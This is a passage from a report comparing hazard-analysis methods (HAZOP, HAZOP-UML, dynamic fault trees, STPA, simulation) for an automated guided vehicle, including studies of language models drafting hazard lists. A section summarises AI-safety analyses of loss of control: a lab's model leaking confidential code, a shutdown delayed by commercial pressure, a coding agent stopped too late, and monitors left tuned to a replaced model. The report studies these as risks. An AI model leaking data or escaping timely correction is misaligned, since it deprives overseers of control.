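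The models named in these studies are GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newest models are far more capable, so the percentages of valid rows are probably out of date. But even if every row were valid, a team would still need to know whether any described a hazard it had overlooked.

### New hazards or plausible rows

Most of the studies don't measure whether language models find hazards that expert teams miss. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the later stages of an STPA, where the number of rows grows fast. By their count, a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe versions of those commands and 320 scenarios that lead to them. The model receives a diagram of the system and drafts 50 rows per prompt, and an engineer dismisses the ones that don't fit. The researchers report high accuracy, but they count a row as accurate if the engineer accepts it as valid. Fifty rewordings of the same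 hazard, such as "the automated guided vehicle doesn't stop for a person in its path", could therefore all count as accurate.

The test case also comes from the *STPA Handbook*, a well-known public text. The model's training data may include the book's own analysis of the case, so the accepted rows may partly reflect memorization. An unpublished design would be a harder test.

Human engineers draw the diagram and list the losses and hazards in this procedure. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives the model the same starting information as the engineers. If the AGV diagram leaves out retraining, the model would have to guess that overrides become training labels.

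Hong and colleagues come closer to measuring novelty. They used GPT-4o in an STPA of a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. The model listed people and organisations with an interest in the product, what each could lose, and the conditions (hazards) that could lead to each loss. For 20 such groups, it produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The researchers then used the model to help merge the hazards into 50 distinct ones.

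Only about one hazard in 23 remained after merging, and some of those left are missing features rather than dangers, such as a lack of personalised recommendations. But Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated many of the others without the analysis. They give the example of the assistant sending people to ecologically sensitive areas, or onto trails in dangerous conditions.

The later steps also exposed a weakness in a safeguard they had just designed, a dashboard for monitoring the assistant. Nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly or keep paying attention after too many notifications. This is an interaction hazard, because the dashboard can display every alert correctly while the person responsible for it has stopped looking. It is closely related to the problem of the AGV's operators becoming used to unnecessary stops. The example is encouraging, but Hong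 and colleagues present it as an illustration and don't compare it with what an expert team would have found unaided. Ignored dashboards are also a common problem, so an experienced safety engineer might have raised this one quickly.

Comparing the hazards a model finds with those an expert team finds, as in the Fraunhofer IKS study, is a better test than counting accepted rows. But if the experts' list defines what counts as complete, the model would get no credit for hazards that only it found, although finding such hazards is the main reason to add a model to the team.

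If a model does work that no team has time for, such as checking all of the roughly 115,000 pairs of deviations on the AGV, someone still has to read the results. If it flagged only 1% of the pairs, the team would need 96 hours to check about 1,150 of them at five minutes each. If most of those made no sense, as in the HAZOP test, the team would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

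### When reviewers start from the model's draft

Companies usually have the model write the first draft and an engineer check it. This puts the engineer in a similar position to a mechanic looking at a pruned fault tree. The draft may be tidy and mostly correct, which makes its gaps harder to notice. Studies that rely on expert reviewers could have the same problem. For example, Fulford and colleagues had a model analyse a portable water production system and asked system experts to judge both the accuracy and the coverage of the results. An expert can judge accuracy by reading the rows, but judging coverage requires thinking of rows that aren't there. It would be safer to have the experts write their own list before they see the model's.

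Siddique tries to calculate how much the draft could cost. Suppose that a model would find 65% of the hazards by itself, and an engineer working alone would find 85%. If the engineer searched for the remaining hazards as well as ever, the two would together find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.95.

Siddique thinks that four things reduce the engineer's ability to find what the draft lacks:

- The draft frames the problem, so only 80% of the hazards remain within easy reach.
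- Checking the draft takes 70% of the engineer's effort, which leaves 30% for an independent search.
- The engineer doubts findings that the model didn't make, and keeps only 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the draft appeared and cut the time to 60%.

Multiplying these together gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, so the engineer keeps only a tenth of their usual ability. The result is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68,

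which is well below the 85% that the engineer would have found alone. By the same formula, the model would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself before this way of working matched the engineer. (Siddique gives 74%, but that appears to be a slip.)

Siddique acknowledges that these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety work. One looks too pessimistic, because an engineer who spends 30% of their effort on an independent search would probably find the easiest hazards first, and so find more than 30% of those they could find. The formula also assumes that the engineer is as good at finding the hazards the model missed as any others, which is optimistic because some hazards, such as the override log, would be hard for both to find.

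With the same starting figures, the model and engineer together do better than the engineer alone only if the engineer keeps at least two-thirds of their ability to find what the draft lacks. In the pruned-tree experiment, people moved about a fifth of the missing share to "other". The two figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but the experiment suggests that keeping two-thirds may be hard.

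There is also some direct evidence that AI assistance can make skilled people worse at a task. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which those with AI help did 19 percentage points worse on tasks that the AI wasn't good at. Finding an unfamiliar interaction hazard may well be another task that AI isn't good at, although consulting differs from hazard analysis.

The order of work is easy to change. An engineer could finish an analysis alone and then ask the model for gaps. By Siddique's figures, this would find 90% of the hazards. Three engineers and a model could also work separately and combine their lists, which would find 88%. It seems odd that three engineers would do worse than one, but Siddique deducts 12 percentage points for blind spots that everyone shares, and only from the separate analyses. Without that deduction they would find over 99%, which isn't believable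 either. The figures don't show which arrangement is better, but both let the engineers think before they see a draft.

A controlled experiment could compare teams that work alone, teams that see the model's draft first, and teams that see it only after finishing their own list. The experimenter would assign teams to these groups at random and give them all the same AGV design. The design would contain hidden interaction hazards, as in the test already suggested for HAZOP teams, and each team's score would be the number it found. Every team should get the same number of hours, so that the effect of the draft isn't confused with the effect of a shorter meeting.

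Until someone tests this, a factory could use the model to generate questions rather than fill in worksheet rows. The language-model program that Elhosary and colleagues reviewed can do both. The model can generate the question "Where does the record of overrides go?" without any information about the supplier's retraining, which somebody in the meeting may know about.

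## Methods designed to find interaction hazards, and how they compare

If one team finds the override loop because someone happens to ask where the log goes, a different team might miss it. Researchers have designed several methods to make such questions routine. Some extend HAZOP or fault trees, while STPA starts from a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system.

### Guide words for exchanges between people and robots

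Guiochet developed HAZOP-UML, which combines HAZOP with the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software and systems. He applies guide words to the conditions of a use, such as helping a patient stand up, and to sequence diagrams, which show the messages between a person and a robot in order. A message can be a spoken word, a pressed button or a push on a handle. The analyst considers how each message's order, timing, content, sender or receiver could deviate from what the designers intended.

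One of the AGV's messages is the operator's override. The guide word "before" gives an override that comes before the operator has looked behind the pallet. Applied to the receiver, "other than" gives an override that restarts a different AGV from the one the operator is watching, and "more" gives a message that reaches more recipients than intended. "More" could lead analysts directly to the retraining problem, because the override restarts the vehicle and also reaches the supplier as a training label.

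An analyst probably wouldn't get that far. Guiochet recommends drawing the robot as a single unit, together with the people and outside systems that interact with it, so the supplier appears only if someone thinks of it as a participant. In one of his case studies, the analyst left out the guide words for senders and receivers because the system had only one robot and one human.

Guiochet reports three case studies. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI both involved a robot arm on a mobile base that works among people in a factory, and the SAPHARI robot carries boxes of parts between workstations, much like the AGV. MIRAS was the walking aid for patients. These totals combine the deviations of conditions and messages:

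| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards on the final list | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month, so the long lists were manageable. The PHRIENDS analyst found a meaning for 45% of the deviations and the SAPHARI analyst for only 6%, yet the SAPHARI analyst identified more hazards. A different person did each study, so part of the difference between the two factory robots' results may come from the analysts rather than the robots.

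For MIRAS, Guiochet compared HAZOP-UML's results with a preliminary hazard analysis that a safety analyst and robotics experts had carried out in a workshop. By his published counts, the workshop had found six of the 16 hazards, and HAZOP-UML found all 16. The ten additional hazards include a robot that gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency, and frequent false alarms, which also start the override loop on the AGV. The analyst also applied guide words to a third type of diagram, which shows how the robot switches between modes, but this added no new hazards.

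This is encouraging but not a strong test. A preliminary analysis is meant to be a quick survey, and Guiochet's own laboratory trained the analysts who used his method. One analyst also did most of each study, and experts checked the diagrams beforehand and the results afterwards. That saves a lot of meeting time, but it removes the discussion in which an operator and a data engineer could connect the override button to the training data.

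The diagrams also leave out the surroundings. Guiochet notes that the same scenario might have different deviations and consequences in bright and poor light, and calls this an open issue. The omission matters more for a learned detector than for a robot that follows written rules. Molloy (2022) addresses this gap with guide words for perception systems. These guide words cover environmental effects and machine learning failures, and Molloy illustrates them with a partial analysis of a road vehicle. An AGV team could use Guiochet's guide words for the operator's messages and Molloy's for the camera.

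### Order and timing in a fault tree

Dynamic fault trees add gates for events whose order matters. Suppose the AGV has a supervisor, a small unit that limits the vehicle to a crawl if the camera fails and keeps the limit on until a technician resets it. If the camera fails first, the vehicle slows down and stays slow even if the supervisor fails later. If the supervisor fails first, nobody notices, and the AGV continues at full speed when the camera fails.

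An ordinary AND gate counts both orders as dangerous. A *priority-AND gate* counts only the one where the inputs fail from left to right, here the supervisor and then the camera. Let F be the probability that a part has failed by a given time, and f the corresponding density. The probability that the gate has failed by time t is then

P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f_supervisor(s) [F_camera(t) − F_camera(s)] ds.

The integral adds up, over every moment s before t, the chance that the supervisor fails at s multiplied by the chance that the camera fails between s and t. Suppose the two parts fail independently, with the same distribution, and each has a 10% chance of failing within a year. The probability that both fail within the year is 0.01, and the supervisor fails first in half of those cases, so the result is 0.005.

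*BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes several other such gates. One represents spare parts that take over in turn, and another a failure, such as the loss of a shared power supply, that causes others with a given probability. Because cut sets ignore order, analysts usually convert the dynamic parts of a tree into a Markov model, which lists the possible states of the system and how fast it moves between them. These models are slow to analyse, so Basgöze and colleagues solve each dynamic part separately and put the result back into an ordinary tree as a single basic event.

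Their trees assume that nobody repairs anything. If a technician tested the supervisor every week and replaced it when necessary, a failure would last half a week on average, and the probability would fall from 0.005 to roughly 0.0001 a year.

The priority-AND gate models the override loop poorly. An analyst might make "operator overrides a stop for a real person" the left input and "supplier retrains the detector" the right one, since the override does harm only if retraining follows. But if the inputs occur in the wrong order, the gate can never fail afterwards. One retraining before the first such override would therefore permanently rule out the hazard in the tree, even though the supplier retrains every month. The analyst could avoid this only by drawing a new pair of events for each month, as in an ordinary fault tree.

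### STPA step by step

In STPA, which is based on Leveson's argument about whole systems, analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the method into four stages.

The analyst first lists the *losses*, which are outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable. For the AGV, these could be an injury, damage to goods or machinery, and a stopped production line. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss, such as "the AGV is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a person" and "the AGV is standing in an escape route". "The detector has failed" does not belong on this list because it describes only one part. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the AGV must always be able to stop before it reaches a person".

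The second stage is to draw the *control structure*. Each controller in it gives commands to something and receives feedback about the result. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. On the AGV, the fleet manager is the software that assigns deliveries:

| Controller | Commands | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Override a stop; emergency stop | Learned controller and vehicle | Warning light; view of the aisle |
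| Fleet manager | Deliveries; speed limits | Learned controller | Position; delays |
| Learned controller | Steer; set speed; stop | Vehicle | Camera; lidar; wheel speed |

In the third stage, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the learned controller's stop command, they might be:

- *Not given:* a person is in the path, and the controller doesn't command a stop.
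- *Given:* the controller stops the AGV across an escape route during a fire alarm.
- *Wrong timing or order:* the controller commands a stop when the person is already less than a metre ahead.
- *Wrong duration:* the controller ends the stop while someone is still behind the pallet and about to step out.

These resemble HAZOP's guide words "no" and "late", but each one also specifies a situation. Stopping is usually the safe choice, but not in the fire alarm example.

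The fourth stage is to work out *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe command could arise or why the vehicle might not carry out a safe one. The analyst looks for causes in each part of the control loop. If the controller doesn't command a stop, its feedback may be wrong, for instance because glare has spoiled the image. Its *process model*, its internal picture of what it controls, may show an empty aisle when somebody is standing behind a pallet. Or its decision rule may require more confidence than the controller has when a person is half hidden.

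### Retraining as a control loop

The analysis so far doesn't cover the retraining problem because the table leaves out the supplier, which is also a controller. The supplier controls the learned controller, its command is the release of a new detector, and its feedback is the override log.

With this row added, the analyst can find the problem quickly by following the usual steps. Under "given", the analyst writes that the supplier releases a detector that reports fewer people beside pallets than the last one. The analyst then examines the supplier's process model and feedback. The supplier believes that an override means nobody was there, and nothing in the log could correct this belief. Analysts check for wrong beliefs and missing feedback as a standard part of this stage, so they can find both problems without already suspecting the overrides.

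The analyst must still include the supplier in the diagram, and published applications suggest that this is easy to leave out. Mylius deliberately covers only the period after a company has deployed its AI system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also cover only systems in operation, and leave AI systems that modify their own training for later work. These limits are reasonable for a first study, but an AGV analysis that adopted them would probably exclude the retraining.

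A factory's analysts could also miss the loop if they draw the system boundary around the factory alone. One simple precaution is to ask who or what can change each box in the diagram. The supplier can change the learned controller. A manager at the factory may approve the supplier's releases, and should then be in the diagram too. The analyst could keep asking this question indefinitely, so they need to decide where to stop, just as with a fault tree.

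### What analysts have found with it in AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) include development as well as operation. They applied STPA to three systems: a linear regression model meant to predict sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system, and a text-to-image model. They found that the main ideas carried over with a few adaptations, and turned these into PHASE, a guide for people without safety training. Four people tried an early draft. PHASE defines losses broadly enough to include harms other than injury, and connects each harm to someone who could reduce it. The evidence for these benefits is mostly the researchers' own reflection on their case studies, so it shows that STPA can be applied to such systems but not that it finds more hazards than other methods would.

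Mylius applies STPA to an AI company that uses a language model for its own research, where the model might leak confidential code. Mylius finds technical causes, such as a bug, and organisational ones. In one scenario, safety staff detect a problem but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure to finish the work, which can happen without any component failing. An earlier safety argument for the same system had not covered some of the causes, but Mylius notes that it was not meant to be exhaustive, and doesn't claim that only STPA could have found the missing ones.

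Barrett and colleagues try to make the fourth stage less dependent on the analyst's imagination. For each part of a control loop, they provide prompts about how AI could contribute to a loss of control, and they demonstrate the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Chambers took a similar checklist approach with HAZOP, but these prompts are tied to specific parts of the loop, which should make them easier to apply. So far they cover only a simple loop with one controller. Extending them to systems with several AI agents, or with controllers that are part human and part AI, would take more work.

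Instead of fault trees and HAZOP, Carlucci and colleagues used three other methods on a generic company whose AI agent writes code:

- *STECA* examines whether the early description of a system assigns every control task to someone. They found about 50 gaps in what AI companies and regulators have published. For example, someone has the authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody is named as having the authority to reduce it. The companies may well have such a person internally.
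- *STPA* produced scenarios in which staff correctly decide to stop an agent but do so too late, because approval takes time or the warning is waiting in a queue.
- *FRAM*, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks at how ordinary variation in several activities can add up to something dangerous, without a failure in any of them.

The FRAM results are the closest to the AGV's override loop. In one pattern, the agent writes code, staff add it to the company's codebase, and the agent reads that codebase before its next task. Over months, the tests and the examples of normal code come to reflect the agent's habits, including its mistakes. In another pattern, the company switches to a new model overnight while its monitors are still set for the old one. The AGV's path planner had the same problem when retraining lowered the confidence scores but nobody changed the planner's threshold.

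They reject HAZOP partly because it assumes clear design intent rather than an adversary. But they acknowledge that FRAM also assumes that nobody is working against the controls, which weakens this objection. FRAM is also meant to describe how people really work, and they had only public documents. They say openly that none of their scenarios has been confirmed in a real company. They also report discarding two FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

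### Two methods on one system

Studies that apply STPA and an older method to the same AI system, and count what each one finds, seem to be rare. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* comes close. The robot supports patients who can't hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. The researchers applied SHARD, the descendant of HAZOP for software, to every step of the procedure, with help from radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts. They then used STPA, and recorded which method led to each change in the robot's requirements:

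| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements refined | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 7 |

SHARD's lead doesn't show it is the better method. The researchers used STPA only for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient, and left out technical faults that SHARD had already covered. In addition, the table counts changes to requirements, and each change may address one hazard or several.

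The changes credited to STPA alone include showing when an automatic decision is still provisional, and making it clear whether the robot or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next step. Both deal with what a person believes about the machine. But only SHARD, a method descended from HAZOP, led to a rule that the robot must wait for a minimum time after the patient changes posture. That rule prevents an interaction hazard. SHARD's five guide words ("omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value") largely overlap with STPA's four kinds of unsafe command. STPA's main advantage may therefore be its diagram and its attention to beliefs and feedback, more than its prompts.

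A better comparison would give each method the whole system and a separate team. The overlap between the teams would then provide a rough estimate of how much both had missed. If one team finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the total is approximately

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a HAZOP team finds 40 hazards on the AGV, an STPA team finds 30, and 20 are the same. The formula estimates a total of 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes every hazard is equally easy to find, and in practice both teams will find the obvious ones. The formula can't be used for the breast-screening robot, because the researchers deliberately kept the two analyses from overlapping.

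In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Seligmann, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues assessed four hazard identification methods on three cases: people working around autonomous haulage vehicles, autonomous longwall mining, and the remote control of processing plants. They wanted to know which methods users would accept as well as which were effective. Acceptance matters because even a thorough method is no help if staff stop using it.

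### Objections to STPA

STPA depends on experts about as much as HAZOP does. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They see this as normal for qualitative methods, and argue that STPA at least records the judgements so that others can check them. This is true of the judgements shown in the diagram, but a reader can't tell from the diagram alone that a supplier has been left out.

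The lists also get long. Mylius's example has at least 24 commands, so the third stage has nearly 100 questions, before anyone has looked for causes. Mylius suggests concentrating on the losses that matter most, which keeps the work manageable, but the analyst has to judge which losses matter most before seeing how they could occur.

STPA doesn't provide probabilities either. An analyst could list "glare affects the camera and the scanner" and "the brakes fail" as two causes of a collision, but the method doesn't show which one the factory should fix first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they had no data on how often anything happens and thought numbers would give a false impression of precision. Mylius similarly argues that expert judgement may be the best option where data are sparse and the stakes are high. Both positions are reasonable for AI companies,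 but a factory can test its scanner in glare and should use the results.

Finally, most of the favourable evidence comes from people who already support the method. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is the most impressive result in this literature, but the judgement was made after the incidents, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the report on the pilot, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The AI studies also come from a small group of people. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both loss-of-control studies, and both teams thank Mylius for advice or comments. The same objection applies to HAZOP-UML, which Guiochet developed and assessed himself.

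If "part-time" meant half of each week, the engineers in the pilot spent about five person-months, at least ten times as long as each HAZOP-UML study took. The systems were too different for a direct comparison, but the extra time would probably matter to a small factory.

### Hazards that nobody imagined

All these methods require somebody to think of a hazard, though the prompts help. Simulation relies less on this. A programmer writes rules for how the AGV, the people and the pallets behave, and a computer runs them thousands of times with different positions, speeds and delays. Some runs will end in a collision that nobody predicted.

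Simulation is especially useful for combinations, such as the AGV's roughly 115,000 pairs of deviations. If a computer needs one minute to simulate each pair, 100 computers could finish in about 19 hours. Somebody would first have to express every deviation as a number, such as "the report arrives 0.3 seconds late". The choice of number matters because a pair that is harmless at 0.3 seconds may be dangerous at 0.6. Rare events also need many runs, as they do in physical trials.

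A simulation can reveal an interaction hazard only if the programmer has modelled the behaviour that causes it. If the simulation includes the operators' overrides and the monthly retraining, the detector's decline will appear even if nobody expected it, but no number of runs will reveal the override loop if the simulated detector never changes. The programmer also has to choose what the simulation reports. If it reports only collisions, a run in which an AGV stops across a fire exit will count as a success. Guiochet planned to use HAZOP-UML as a starting point for virtual test environments, which makes sense because the list of deviations shows what the simulation should be able to vary.

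Monitoring the factory in operation can reveal hazards that are missing from every diagram and simulation. Injuries are too rare to be useful for this, but near misses may be common enough. If a hazard injured someone once in ten years and caused 100 near misses for every injury, there would be about ten near misses a year. The scanner could record a near miss whenever a person appears within two metres of a moving AGV and the detector hasn't reported them. Nobody would need to know the cause in advance. A fixed set of test images could show the detector's decline earlier, but only if someone had thought to include people beside pallets.

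Monitoring can also show whether existing protections still work as people assume. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how long staff take to act on a warning, how much work each reviewer has, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force and for how long. On the shop floor, an exception might be a higher speed limit that a manager allowed for one busy week and never removed, so it still applies a year later. No component has failed in this case, and the original analysis would still look correct.

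Monitoring finds a hazard only after people are exposed to it, and the first sign could be an injury rather than a near miss. Someone also has to read the records. Monitoring should therefore follow an analysis of the design, not replace it.

### Dividing the work between the methods

In a presentation on adapting risk assessment for AI, HSE (2025) proposes combining HAZOP, fault trees, layer of protection analysis and FMECA (failure mode and effects analysis that also ranks failures by how critical they are). One advantage is that industrial engineers already know all four methods. But none of them requires drawing the control loops, so finding the override problem would still depend on how the HAZOP team worded the purpose of the log.

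For the AGV, a better combination would start with STPA's diagram:

1. *STPA* sets the boundary of the system and identifies the loops, including the supplier's retraining and the operators' overrides. The analyst writes down what each controller believes and which feedback supports it.
2. *HAZOP* covers the flows in that diagram, along with the steps of data collection and labelling. The team adds the details of the shop floor, such as wet floors and crouching people. For exchanges between the operator and the vehicle, it can use the guide words from HAZOP-UML.
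3. *Fault trees* cover the few outcomes that several protections are supposed to prevent, such as a collision. The analyst uses them to look for shared causes and to compare possible improvements, and adds dynamic gates only where the order of events makes a difference.
4. *Simulation* covers distances, delays and combinations that are too numerous for a meeting.
5. *Monitoring* checks the assumptions from the earlier steps and records near misses. When an assumption turns out to be wrong, the team returns to the diagram.

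The breast-screening study divided the work differently, using SHARD for technical deviations and STPA for human actions. This avoids duplication, but it would be risky for the AGV because the override loop combines human and technical actions.

A small factory may not have time for all five steps, but it could draw the diagram in an afternoon if someone from the supplier is there to explain what happens to the log.
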